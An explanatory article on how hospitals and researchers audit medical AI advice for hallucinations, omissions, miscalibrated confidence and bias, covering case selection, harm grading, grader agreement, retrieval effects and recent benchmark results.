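# Auditing medical AI advice for hallucination, misplaced confidence and bias

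## What medical AI advice is and how it goes wrong

Medical AI advice is any suggestion about a diagnosis, test, treatment or referral that a large language model produces for a clinician or a patient. A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a passage one small piece at a time. Products such as ChatGPT let people use one through conversation. Much of the advice is good, but some of it contains invented facts, omits a step the patient needs, sounds equally confident whether it is right or wrong, or changes because of a detail that is irrelevant to the illness. An audit measures how often each of these problems occurs, using cases for which clinicians have decided in advance which answers are acceptable.

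### The tools

The most familiar tool is the general chatbot, which answers medical questions as it answers any others, using what the model learned in training and, in many products, a web search. In July 2026, OpenAI began letting US users connect their medical records and Apple Health data to ChatGPT (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). ChatGPT can now receive parts of a patient's chart along with a question, so it can give bad advice by misreading the chart even when its general medical information is correct.

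Clinical reference tools add a retrieval step. The software turns the clinician's question into a search, ranks passages from guidelines and journals, and adds the best ones to the model's input. The model then writes an answer with citations. OpenEvidence is the best-known American example. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) found that adding a search lowered the rate of false statements but did not eliminate them. It helped less where a model failed to reconcile the retrieved text with what it had learned in training. The search can also miss the right passage, or the model can apply a correct passage to the wrong sort of patient. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) reports that OpenEvidence gave a dangerously high drug dose in one case and misread research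 in another. It is disputed whether such tools beat general chatbots. Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, describes a contested study in which general models outscored OpenEvidence on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and notes that few independent evaluations of either exist.

Assistants built into the electronic health record read the chart directly. They summarise it, draft discharge instructions and care plans, and propose replies to patients' messages. These tasks can affect treatment, even though many look clerical. A summary that omits an allergy will affect the next prescription, and the clinician who relies on that summary may never open the original note.

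Agents also act, by placing orders or issuing prescriptions. Stanford Medicine (2026) noted in January that Utah had just begun piloting AI-supported prescribing. With the other tools, a person reads the advice before anything happens to the patient. An agent can leave less time for that review, or none, depending on how much approval its operator requires.

### How many people use them

The best figures on clinicians' use of medical AI come from usage logs. A study in *JAMA* in October 2026 followed about 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners on OpenEvidence. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, and clinicians submitted some 270 million queries over that time. About 52% of the queries concerned clinical decisions. The share of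 questions outside the clinician's own specialty ranged from 35% to 88%, with emergency medicine the highest, according to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026). The study covers only OpenEvidence, which employs three of its authors, and has no data on whether the answers were right.

A third of physicians' questions concerned treatment, and only 13.9% concerned diagnosis. Yet *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language commentary on the *JAMA* study from the site iamedicale, points out that most published evaluations test diagnosis or questions in the style of licensing exams. It remains largely unknown how reliable these tools are for choosing a drug or a dose, which is closer to what people use them for.

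Surveys give a wider view but define AI use more loosely. The American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026) reported that 81% of physicians "use AI in their practices", up from 38% in 2023. According to the underlying report, AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), that figure combines the 72% who had at least one AI use in their practice with another 9% who were unsure what their practice offered. The 72% is therefore the better figure to quote, although it still includes uses such as billing codes and translation. For advice in the narrower sense, 39% used AI to summarise research and standards of care, up from 13% in 2024, and 17% used it to assist with diagnosis, up from 12%. The AMA collected those answers in January and February. By November, more than half of physicians in a survey by Doximity, which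 sells AI tools to doctors, reported using AI every day, according to *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026).

KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, polled 2,480 US adults in May 2026 and found that 29% used AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports an earlier poll in which 32% had used them in the past year. In October 2025, the Pew Research Center found that about two in ten adults got health information from chatbots at least sometimes, as PBS reported. These figures need not conflict, because the polls asked different questions. In KFF's May poll, 44% of adults doubted that they could tell true from false health information from a chatbot. Monthly users were more confident than others (69% against 51%), but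 the poll did not test whether they were any better at it.

### How a model produces an answer

A model generates an answer one token at a time rather than looking up a stored one. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating until the answer is complete.

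Suppose a clinician asks a model which antibiotic to give for an uncomplicated bladder infection. When the answer reaches the drug's name, the model might assign a probability of 62% to nitrofurantoin, 25% to trimethoprim, 8% to fosfomycin and 5% to everything else. (These numbers are invented and treat each name as a single token.) The model then picks a name at random according to those probabilities. If it picks trimethoprim, the following sentences give a dose and a rationale for trimethoprim, and they read as smoothly as the sentences about nitrofurantoin would have. Someone who asks three times has only about a one in four chance of getting the same drug every time.

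That variation may be harmless, since more than one of these drugs can be a reasonable choice. But one good answer is weak evidence that a tool is safe. If the remaining 5% of answers are dangerous, a clinician who asks the question once will probably not see one, while a hospital whose staff ask it a thousand times a year will see about fifty.

Developers can make token selection less random by lowering a setting called temperature, which concentrates the choice on the most likely tokens. Answers can still vary at low temperature. Servers process many requests together, which can cause small rounding differences that change the choice between two almost equally likely tokens. A retrieval tool may find different passages from one day to the next, and the vendor may have replaced the model. Many current models also write long intermediate reasoning before they answer, so two runs can diverge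 well before a drug name appears.

The same mechanism explains why fluent wording is no guide to accuracy. Training gives a model an enormous number of examples of confident clinical writing, but far fewer of the correct dose of a particular drug for a patient with failing kidneys. The model can therefore write a confident paragraph reliably but still get the dose wrong. Nearly all its answers are fluent, including the wrong ones, so fluency doesn't help readers tell them apart. Hesitation often does help them judge a human colleague's answer, and they carry the habit of relying on it over to AI. Citations also call for caution. According to *OpenEvidence*'s summary, the editorial that accompanied the *JAMA* study warned that a reference doesn't guarantee that the source was read correctly or applied correctly to the patient.

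An auditor can use three measures of confidence in place of the missing hesitation. The first is stated confidence, which is the model's answer when asked how sure it is. The second is token probability, the probability the model assigns to each piece of text, which some developers expose. The third is sample consistency, which is how often the answers agree when the auditor asks the same question several times. None of these directly measures the chance that the advice is right. Stated confidence is generated text. The 62% above is the probability that a certain word comes next, and it would fall if the model divided the probability between a drug's generic name and its brand name. A model that has learned an outdated guideline can also give the same wrong answer every time.

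### Four faults

A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the patient's record or medical evidence. In one example from Kim and colleagues, a model working from a published case report listed an irregular pulse among the patient's emergency department findings, and a physician marked the entry as inaccurate. An irregular pulse might lead a clinician to look for atrial fibrillation, a rhythm disorder that is often treated with blood thinners. Kim and colleagues define medical hallucination more broadly, as any misleading medical content, so rates measured under their definition are not directly comparable with rates measured under a stricter one.

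An error of omission is a failure to recommend a test, treatment, question or referral that the patient needs. For example, a man with new, severe back pain who can no longer pass urine needs an emergency scan, because something may be compressing the nerves at the base of his spine. Advice to take painkillers and stay active would suit most people with back pain and may contain no false statement, but it omits the scan. Omissions are harder to catch than hallucinations because there is no false statement to check against the chart, so the reader must already know what the advice should have included.

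Misplaced confidence is a mismatch between how sure a model appears and how often it is right. For example, a tool is overconfident if it labels each of twenty rash diagnoses "95% certain" but gets only fourteen right. This fault shows only across many answers, because even a well-calibrated tool will be wrong on about one in twenty of the answers it gives at 95%. A tool can also be underconfident, hedging everything so that the clinician has no reason to act on its good advice.

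Spurious sensitivity is a change in advice caused by a detail that should not affect the clinical decision. For example, a model might recommend emergency care for a 54-year-old man with chest pain on exertion, but recommend a routine appointment when the message adds that he prefers to go by his middle name. A single change like this could be due to chance, so an auditor must first measure how often the advice changes when the same message is submitted repeatedly. Deciding which details are irrelevant also takes clinical judgment. A patient's sex should not change how an emergency department treats a broken wrist, but it should change which causes are considered for lower abdominal pain.

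A single answer can have several of these faults, but auditors count them separately because they have different remedies. For example, better retrieval may reduce hallucinations but not stop answers from changing with the patient's name.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model's confidence can be judged on calibration and discrimination, which people often confuse. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones.

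A model can have either without the other. A tool that gave every answer 80% confidence and was right 80% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would be useless for deciding which answers to check because it never varies. Another tool might give 99% to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one, and be wrong half the time. Its stated confidence would be far too high, but a hospital that knew the pattern could catch every error by sending all the 95% answers to a clinician.

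Whether calibration or discrimination matters more depends on how the tool is used. A clinician deciding whether the stated chance of a correct diagnosis justifies a risky treatment needs calibration, because the decision depends on the number itself. A hospital choosing which answers to send for human review needs discrimination. Poor calibration is usually easier to repair than poor discrimination. With enough graded answers, an analyst can find that answers the tool labels "95%" are right about 70% of the time and relabel them, but relabelling cannot separate right answers from wrong ones with the same score.

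### Who audits what

The developer tests the tool before release. Only the developer can inspect how the model was built, retrain it, and run very large numbers of cases cheaply. But it does not have the setting where the tool will be used, including a particular hospital's patients, drug list and abbreviations, and the way its staff phrase questions. The hospital therefore has to test the tool in that setting before buying it, and keep testing while the tool is in use, because both the patients and the software change.

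The clinician makes the last check on each recommendation and is the only one of the three who can examine the patient. This check is also the most exposed to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny. According to usage figures, clinicians often consult these tools outside their own field, where they are least equipped to notice a wrong answer or a missing step.

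Some advice is not covered by every part of this arrangement. Stanford Medicine says doctors often bypass their hospital's IT department to use AI, and a hospital is unlikely to have audited a tool it didn't choose. A patient who uses a chatbot without a clinician has only the developer's tests to rely on. In a March 2026 KFF poll, 19% of those who used AI for health information said that being unable to afford a provider was a major reason, so some of them may never have a clinician check the advice.

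Published research fills few of the gaps. *Large language models in healthcare* (Ferreira and Rosa, 2026) reviewed 78 studies found in searches that ran to April 2026. Only nine involved real clinical use, while 17 simulated a clinical workflow and 52 relied on benchmarks or old records. Only 18 of the 78 reported any analysis of bias, and nine described monitoring after deployment.

### Which model a number describes

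Most published tests used models older than those now on sale. Of the 78 studies that Ferreira and Rosa reviewed, 49 tested proprietary models of roughly the GPT-4 class, a generation from 2023. Kim and colleagues used systems such as GPT-4o, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which were current in early 2025. Peer review and grading by physicians take months, and developers release new models faster than that.

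An old error rate probably overstates how often a newer model gets medical facts wrong. It is less useful for judging the other faults, because a model can become more accurate and still be overconfident or easily swayed by an irrelevant sentence. Test methods stay useful longer than results, because a hospital can rerun an old test on a new model. Before using a published figure, a reader should check the exact model and version, the date of the test, and whether the model had a search tool. The product's name is not enough to identify the model, because a vendor can change the model without renaming the product.

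## Building a case set and grading errors in the advice

A hospital that tests a tool on its own cases does much of the work before the tool answers anything. It has to decide what the tool is for, collect suitable cases and write down which answers are acceptable. Graders can then compare the tool's answers with the acceptable ones and judge how much harm each error could do.

Suppose a hospital intends to give its urgent care doctors an AI assistant that reads a short case summary and proposes a plan. The hospital's auditors submit 200 past cases, one at a time, and collect an answer to each.

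### Fixing the use and choosing the cases

The auditors first define the intended use by writing down who will ask, about which patients, and what will happen to the answer. An assistant that proposes a plan to a doctor who has examined the patient needs different cases from a chatbot that tells someone at home whether to come in. The errors that matter also differ, because the doctor may notice that the plan omits a blood test, but the person at home may have no way of knowing that "rest and fluids" was the wrong advice.

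The audit should also test the version of the product that staff will use, with the same search tool and the sort of wording they would type. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested 20 recent language models and four clinical reference tools on a benchmark. Wherever the team had both results, clinical products scored lower when cases were typed in by hand than when they were sent through an automated connection, though the tests took place on different dates, which may explain some of the gap. An instruction to give a complete plan improved the general models' scores but worsened those of the clinical tools. A hospital that tests with a carefully written prompt may therefore learn little about the answers its staff will get from a hurried one.

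Cases should come from local practice. A random sample of recent ones is the best guide to ordinary use, but it contains few rare emergencies. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, sampled 213 prescriptions at random from a Chinese teaching hospital. Pharmacists judged 62 of them inappropriate, but none contained a clinically significant drug interaction, so the study could not show whether the model would catch one. Auditors can add a second set of deliberately chosen dangerous cases, as long as they report its results separately, because a combined failure rate would depend on how many dangerous cases they added.

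Some cases should be incomplete, because real questions often leave out the medication list or the kidney function, and the best answer may be to ask for it. People who write tests tend to fill such gaps because a complete case is easier to grade. Wu and colleagues began with 4,356 questions that primary care doctors at Stanford Health Care had sent electronically to specialists in 2023 and 2024. Three physicians picked 149 candidates and changed incidental details to hide the patients' identities. Specialists then approved 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties. In 61% of cases, the reviewers adjusted the recommendations slightly or added missing details. The team acknowledges that the added information may have improved both the models' and the physicians' performance. A hospital can avoid this problem by leaving the gaps in and listing "asks about kidney function" among the acceptable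 answers.

The cases should also stay private, because a developer could train a model on them. Wu and colleagues published 30% of their cases and held back the rest. As a check, they trained one small model on the public cases. It scored almost perfectly on those and much worse on the private ones. None of the models in the main test showed this pattern. Developers can have their own tool tested on the benchmark by giving MAST, the project that runs the leaderboard, a connection to the tool. This does not replace a local test, because the benchmark's cases come from Stanford.

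### Setting the acceptable answers

Graders judge the advice against a reference standard, which is the correct answer or a range of acceptable answers. Specialists should write this standard before they see the model's advice. Otherwise, a plausible plan from the model can become the standard, and a grader who has just read a fluent answer may not think of a step it left out.

A useful reference standard sorts actions into those the answer must include, those it may include and those it must not. For the man with new back pain who can no longer pass urine, the answer must recommend an emergency scan, may suggest painkillers and must not advise waiting a week. Graders can use the list of required actions to detect omissions without thinking of the missing steps themselves.

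NOHARM uses this approach on a much larger scale than a hospital could manage. Wu and colleagues asked eight models for good and bad actions in each case and got 17,278 suggestions. After merging near-duplicates, they had 4,249 actions, such as ordering a particular test or starting a particular drug at a stated dose. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated every action without seeing one another's ratings. A hospital could start with perhaps five required and five forbidden actions per case.

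Specialists sometimes disagree and make mistakes. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, cite a study of orthodontic chatbots in which the three orthodontists who set the standard agreed only moderately. Liu and colleagues had two supervising pharmacists assess each prescription without seeing the model's output, and a deputy chief pharmacist settled disagreements. The panel later rechecked the prescriptions it had passed but the model or the study's pharmacists had flagged, and found three that were inappropriate. An audit should allow for such corrections but also report the original result. Rechecking only disputed cases will miss some of the panel's mistakes.

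### Splitting an answer into claims

Graders split each answer into claims they can check separately. Suppose the assistant writes, "She has stage 4 kidney disease, so avoid nitrofurantoin, as the national guideline advises." That sentence makes three claims, any of which could be false while the others are true. The grader checks the kidney disease against the patient's record, the advice about the drug against its label or a guideline, and the attribution against the national guideline.

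The grader has to check that a cited paper exists, that it supports the claim, and that its patients resemble the one in the case. Software can check whether the paper exists, but it can mistake a failed search for an invented paper. Allaf and Ozcan put 100 orthodontic questions to five models and looked up the citations in two bibliographic databases. When they counted every unconfirmed citation as a hallucination, 449 of the 500 answers contained at least one. That figure fell to 371 when they counted only citations that the databases definitely did not hold, since the other 78 answers had been flagged only for lookups that never completed. Some citations were still invented. In 69 answers, the software could not confirm a single citation, and none of the 143 digital identifiers in those answers existed when Allaf and Ozcan checked them.

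An unsupported claim is not always wrong, either. The same authors used software to flag answers with several unsourced numbers, such as the force to apply to a tooth. When they reviewed the 53 flagged answers, they found an incorrect number in only nine. In 36, the numbers were acceptable but unsourced, and they could not settle the other eight. An auditor who relied on the software alone would have reported almost six times as many numerical errors as the authors found.

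After checking the claims, the grader goes through the list of required actions and marks any that the answer left out.

### Questions about things that do not exist

Auditors can invent a drug, a protocol or a clinical trial and ask about it, and they will know the right answer without a panel of experts. A good answer says that no such thing appears to exist, or asks what the user meant. An answer that gives a dose for an invented drug is a hallucination.

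Of Allaf and Ozcan's 100 questions, 45 included something made up. Twenty of these asked about the made-up item directly, and the other 25 mentioned it in passing within a realistic clinical question, for instance by listing a fictitious type of brace among real ones. Clinically consequential errors appeared in 60 of the 225 answers to these 45 questions (27%), but in only 5 of the 275 answers to ordinary questions (2%). The error rate was nearly as high when the question mentioned the made-up item in passing (25%) as when it asked about the item directly (29%).

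The contrast with ordinary questions is partly a product of the method. Under the coding rules, a fabricated protocol counted only if the question included an invention, so a protocol that a model made up in reply to an ordinary question would have gone uncounted. The probes still exposed a real weakness, and clinicians do sometimes misremember the name of a drug or trial. The result shows how easily a false premise misleads a model, and auditors should keep it separate from the error rate on real cases.

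The auditors should search for each invented name before using it in a probe, since it may belong to a product sold in another country. They should also include some real but obscure drugs, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by rejecting every unfamiliar name.

### Grading errors by harm

A count of false statements is a poor measure of safety because it gives a wrong page number the same weight as a tenfold overdose. Graders therefore judge each error or omission by what would happen to the patient if the clinician followed the answer exactly as written.

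In NOHARM, three physicians rated every action from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means that the answer should include the action, and 3 or less means that it should not. Ratings from 4 to 6 are uncertain and carry no harm grade. Leaving out an action rated 9 or recommending one rated 1 is a severe error. Errors on actions rated 8 or 2 are moderate, and those on actions rated 7 or 3 are mild. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians agreed; otherwise, the team lowered it by one grade. This keeps a single cautious rater from inflating the rate of severe errors, but it also lowers the grade of an error that two of the three physicians consider severe.

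Kim and colleagues used a different scale in their review of answers about published case reports. Physicians highlighted each suspect passage, chose its type of hallucination from a list and rated its risk from 0 (no risk) to 5 (catastrophic). This scale suits false statements well but is less suited to omissions, because there is no passage to highlight.

Allaf and Ozcan show how much grading can change a result. They separated errors that could alter treatment from those that would waste a clinician's time or make an answer harder to verify. About 90% of answers contained a hallucination, but only 13% contained one that could alter treatment. Grading by severity also changed the comparison between models. Overall hallucination rates ranged from 73% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 100% for Llama 3.3, whereas rates of treatment-altering errors ranged from 10% to 16%, and no two models differed reliably.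 Most of the ranking by overall rate reflected how the models cited sources. Llama 3.3 gave almost 11 citations per answer, nearly half of which were missing from the databases, while Claude Opus 4.5 gave three, of which about a sixth were missing.

The two authors drew these boundaries themselves, after the main analysis. When they tried six other ways of drawing them, the overall rate was still about two to eight times the treatment-altering rate. The study was also too small to rule out a real difference of six percentage points between models. It shows most clearly that a "hallucination rate" reported on its own can mostly reflect bad references. Bad references still matter because clinicians can't use them to check the advice.

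### How the unit of counting changes the rate

In the invented audit, the 200 answers contain ten claims each, or 2,000 in all. The graders find 40 unsupported claims, spread over 30 answers. In 18 of those answers, at least one unsupported claim is serious, meaning it could lead to significant harm. The other 12 contain only minor ones. Another 35 answers have no unsupported claims but omit a required action. The hospital fails any answer that contains a serious unsupported claim or omits a required action, so 53 answers fail and 147 pass.

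| What the auditors count | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 40 of 2,000 claims | 2% |
| Answers with any unsupported claim | 30 of 200 answers | 15% |
| Answers with a serious unsupported claim | 18 of 200 answers | 9% |
| Answers that omit a required action | 35 of 200 answers | 17.5% |
| Answers that fail | 53 of 200 answers | 26.5% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise the assistant as "98% accurate" even though it fails more than a quarter of the time. The 2% error rate is per claim, but a clinician acts on a whole answer, and one serious error is enough to make that answer fail. The 2% also excludes omitted actions, the most common reason for failure, because they are not among the 2,000 claims.

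The rate per answer also depends on the length of the answers. If each claim independently had a 2% chance of being unsupported, the chance that a ten-claim answer contained at least one unsupported claim would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. The audit found 15% because some answers contained several. With twenty claims per answer, the chance would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. A model that gives longer answers can therefore look much worse than one with the same error rate per claim that gives shorter answers. But the model with shorter answers may omit more. Reporting both rates alongside the omissions shows this trade-off.

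With a sample of 200, the 95% confidence interval for the 26.5% failure rate runs from about 21% to 33%, so a second tool that failed on 24% of the cases would not clearly be better. Rare errors are even harder to measure. If one answer in a hundred contained a potentially fatal mistake, a sample of 200 would contain none of these mistakes about 13% of the time.

### Whether the graders agree

At least two clinicians should grade each answer independently, without knowing which model wrote it. Suppose both graders in the invented audit fail the same 43 answers and pass the same 137. They disagree about the other 20, of which the first grader fails 7 and the second fails 13. A third clinician reviews those 20 and fails 10, so 53 answers fail in total.

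The two graders agreed on 180 of 200 answers, or 90%. This overstates their consistency, because two people who pass most answers will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The first grader failed 25% of the answers and the second failed 28%. Two graders who assigned those proportions at random would both fail 7% of the answers and both pass 54%, so they would agree on 61% by chance. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is (0.90 − 0.61) ÷ (1 − 0.61), or 0.74. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Researchers usually regard a value above about 0.6 as substantial. A much lower value often means that the grading rules are unclear, and the remedy is to rewrite them and grade again.

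Kappa is unreliable when errors are rare. Allaf and Ozcan reported a perfect 1.00 for three kinds of error, but each occurred only three to six times in the 50 answers that both graders read. They caution against treating these scores as proof of reliability.

Graders can also agree closely and share a bias. Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, asked three surgeons to grade answers about mouth cancer, some written with access to a guideline and some without. The team removed the citations to hide which answers were which, but when asked to guess, the surgeons were right 98.5% of the time. Their scores agreed almost perfectly, but one guideline-based tool's average had risen from 3.80 to 4.78 out of 5 since an earlier round of grading. The team considers this consistent with graders expecting such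 answers to be better. Auditors comparing a tool that searches with one that does not should also ask graders to guess which tool wrote each answer. If the graders guess well, the auditors should rely more on checks against a written list.

### Error rates in recent tests

The several versions of NOHARM cover different models and report different figures. For the newest version, Wu and colleagues ran the main tests in May and June 2026 and found potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The four clinical reference tools had the lowest rates, with no reliable differences among them. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors across all systems, so an audit that looked only for false statements would have missed most of them.

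The team also scored an imaginary adviser that recommended nothing at all. It made a severe error in 37% of cases, more than any model. This baseline matters because many patients wait a long time for a specialist, and for them the alternative to imperfect advice may be none. It doesn't show that a model is safer than a physician, who would rarely do nothing. (The paper's separate randomised study found that physicians with AI help wrote better plans than those without.)

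NOHARM's rates describe what could happen if a clinician treated the answer as a complete consultation. The grading was strict and often counted an action as omitted when the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model or a physician might not have treated as part of the question. The cases were also puzzling ones that a doctor had already decided to refer. A hospital should therefore not expect the same rates in its own clinics, and can learn its own rates only by monitoring the tool in use.

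Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026) tests newer models on a narrower decision. It gives results for 20 models on 900 synthetic patients, 640 with a potentially dangerous condition and 260 without. Each model read a summary of symptoms and history and could flag one dangerous condition, which counted as escalating the patient to tests or urgent care. Cortico builds clinical software, so it has a stake in the results, although it publishes its rules and limitations in unusual detail.

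A benchmark that counted only missed emergencies would reward a model for escalating everyone, so MedSafe-Dx gives a score of zero to the policy of flagging every patient as a possible heart attack. The penalty is 7 points for missing a dangerous case and 1 point for escalating a harmless case or escalating a dangerous one for the wrong reason. A heart attack is the wrong reason in 74.4% of the dangerous cases, so flagging one every time has an average penalty of 0.744 points per dangerous case and 1 per harmless case, or 0.872 with the two groups weighted equally. Claude Opus 5.5 missed 1.9% of dangerous cases, gave the wrong reason in 5.3% and escalated 27.7% of harmless ones. Its average penalty was about 0.23, which is 73.5% lower than 0.872, so its score is 73.5.

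| Model or policy | Score | Dangerous cases missed | Harmless cases escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.5 | 1.9% | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.8 | 2.2% | 27.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.5 | 2.5% | 27.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.9 | 2.0% | 40.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −116.6 | 49.4% | 6.9% |
| Escalate everyone | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Escalate no one | −301.4 | 100% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 missed about as few dangerous cases as Claude Opus 5.5, but it raised many more false alarms. Counting only misses would have made the two look about equally good. The top five models' scores were too close to rank them reliably. A higher price did not reliably mean better answers. On Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard*, GPT-6 Luna, which cost $0.46 for all 900 answers, did not score reliably below GPT-6 Astra, which cost $21.97.

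The weak point of MedSafe-Dx is its reference standard. An earlier version assigned the same level of danger to every patient with a given condition. Anaemia, for example, counted as harmless even in someone on a blood thinner who was passing black stools, a sign of internal bleeding. When the company audited 150 cases, the old labels were wrong in 37 of the 142 that its reviewers could decide. The company then rewrote the rules and set ambiguous cases aside, but those cases were harder. In the audit, the reviewers judged 27% of model answers unsafe on the cases that the new rules set aside, against 15% on those they kept, so the published scores probably make the models look safer than they are. The reviewers were also AI models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which rank second and fourth on the benchmark's leaderboard, and Claude Opus 5.5 helped to draft the rules. Clinicians were still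 checking the ratings when the company released the results in October 2026.

Training a model specially for medicine does not guarantee fewer hallucinations. In the latest version of their study, Kim and colleagues compared eleven models on seven tasks designed to provoke hallucinations. General-purpose models answered without hallucinating a median of 76.6% of the time, against 51.3% for models trained specially for medicine. Physicians who audited the remaining errors attributed most of them to faulty reasoning about causes or timing, not to missing facts. A hospital should therefore be wary of choosing a model because it is labeled "medical". The physicians' finding also suggests that search tools can help only so much, because looking up a fact will not correct a mistaken inference from it.

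### What retrieval changes

Liu and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model that the hospital could run on its own server, twice on each of their 213 prescriptions. On the first run, the model relied on what it had learned in training. On the second, software looked up each drug by its code and added the relevant parts of the official package insert to the prompt. The model hallucinated on 42 prescriptions (19.7%) in the first run and 10 (4.7%) in the second. The added text eliminated hallucinations on 33 prescriptions and introduced one on another. Nine prescriptions had hallucinations in both runs.

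The original 42 hallucinations were 19 cases of wrong dosing advice, 16 invented drug interactions and 7 false indications (uses for which the drug is not meant). Eight of the 10 that remained were interaction errors, mostly in prescriptions for more than two drugs. Each insert describes one drug, so the model still had to combine several inserts, and it kept making mistakes when it did. The study did not grade severity. It also counted hallucinations only where the model had reported a problem, so it would have missed any in the model's reasons for approving a prescription.

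Vollmer and colleagues found a similar drop when they tested five models on 50 questions drawn from a German guideline on mouth cancer, with and without passages from the guideline. According to an automated grader, the share of answers with hallucinated content fell from 42% without the passages to 4% with them. Accuracy improved a good deal in the weaker models but little or not at all in the strongest, which already answered most questions correctly. Retrieval still helped those models by reducing hallucinated content.

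Both studies tested retrieval under favourable conditions. Every question had an answer in the documents that the software supplied, and graders judged the answers mainly against those same documents. In a clinic, the relevant document may be missing or out of date, or two guidelines may conflict. A hospital can test for this by including questions that its tool's library does not cover and checking whether the answers disclose the gap. NOHARM offers broader but less controlled evidence. Its clinical reference tools outperformed the general models on questions that were not written to fit a particular document, although the tools and models differ in more than retrieval.

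### Using another model as the grader

Grading by hand is slow. If two clinicians each spent ten minutes on every answer, grading 200 answers would take them almost 70 hours in total, and the hospital would have to repeat the work whenever the vendor changed the model. Many researchers therefore use a second model to grade the answers.

Automated grading works best when the grader has a detailed list to apply. In NOHARM, one model picked out the actions in each answer and matched them to the physicians' list, and another reviewed the matches. The list already contained the clinical judgments, so the grader only had to decide whether an answer included an action such as "order a urine culture". Wu and colleagues compared the results with 1,410 judgments by three physicians. The grader's average kappa with the physicians was 0.80, about the same as the physicians' agreement with one another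 (0.78).

Models do much worse when asked for an overall score without such a list. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites an experiment by Nasser in which different models scored the same answers and barely agreed. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.042, on a scale where, as with kappa, 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Each model was consistent with itself, so repeating the grading with the same model would not have exposed the problem. *No-Harm-Jury* proposes using a panel of different models, because varied panels outperformed a single large grader in earlier work. A panel can reduce the effect of one model's quirks, but it can't correct a mistake that all its members learned from the same outdated source.

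A model may also favour answers that resemble its own. Wu and colleagues checked for this by repeating the grading with models from other companies, and OpenAI's models still ranked ahead when Claude or Gemini did the grading. A hospital can do the same on a smaller scale by choosing a grader from a different developer than the tool's. It should also record the grader's exact version, because a new grader can change the failure rate even when the tool hasn't changed.

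Clinicians still need to grade a random sample by hand, including answers that the automated grader passed. If they review only the answers it failed, they will find good answers that it wrongly rejected but miss the dangerous ones that it passed.

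## Measuring whether stated confidence matches accuracy

The hospital knows from grading that 147 of the assistant's 200 answers pass and 53 fail. A doctor using the assistant doesn't see the grades, but can ask it to state its confidence. The auditors therefore record a confidence score for every answer and check whether the scores match the grades.

### Where a confidence score comes from

Stated confidence is the easiest score to get, because the auditor only has to ask. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) had the model answer a question, then showed it the question and its answer in a second message and asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100. This works with any product that accepts a follow-up question, and it adds one short message per answer. The wording of the confidence question should match what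 the graders judge. In the invented audit, the auditors ask for the chance that the plan contains no serious unsupported claim and omits no required action. If they asked only "How certain are you?", the model might rate only its diagnosis instead of the whole plan.

Token probabilities take no extra computation to obtain, but the developer has to expose them. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) had to leave out Claude and Gemini because they could not access those models' probabilities. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) could not get them for GPT-5. A hospital that runs an open model on its own server can read the probabilities directly.

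Token probability suits multiple-choice questions, where the software can read the probability of each option's letter. Free text is harder because an answer contains many tokens. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a wrong diagnosis, "anticholinergic toxicity", which the model wrote as five tokens. The first token, "Ant", had a low probability, but the other four were highly predictable once the model had written it. The average was therefore fairly high, at 0.754, despite the model's uncertainty at the start of the diagnosis.

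Sample consistency needs no special access, only repeated runs of the same case. Since "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are the same answer, the software first has to group answers by meaning. *HalluScan* (2026) describes a common method, in which a language model compares two answers and puts them in the same group if each implies the other. The share of answers in the largest group can serve as the confidence score. Semantic entropy also takes account of how the remaining answers are spread:

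H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of answers in group k. If all ten runs agree, H is 0. If seven runs recommend nitrofurantoin and three recommend trimethoprim, H is 0.61. If one of those three recommends fosfomycin instead, H rises to 0.80, although the largest group still has 70% of the answers.

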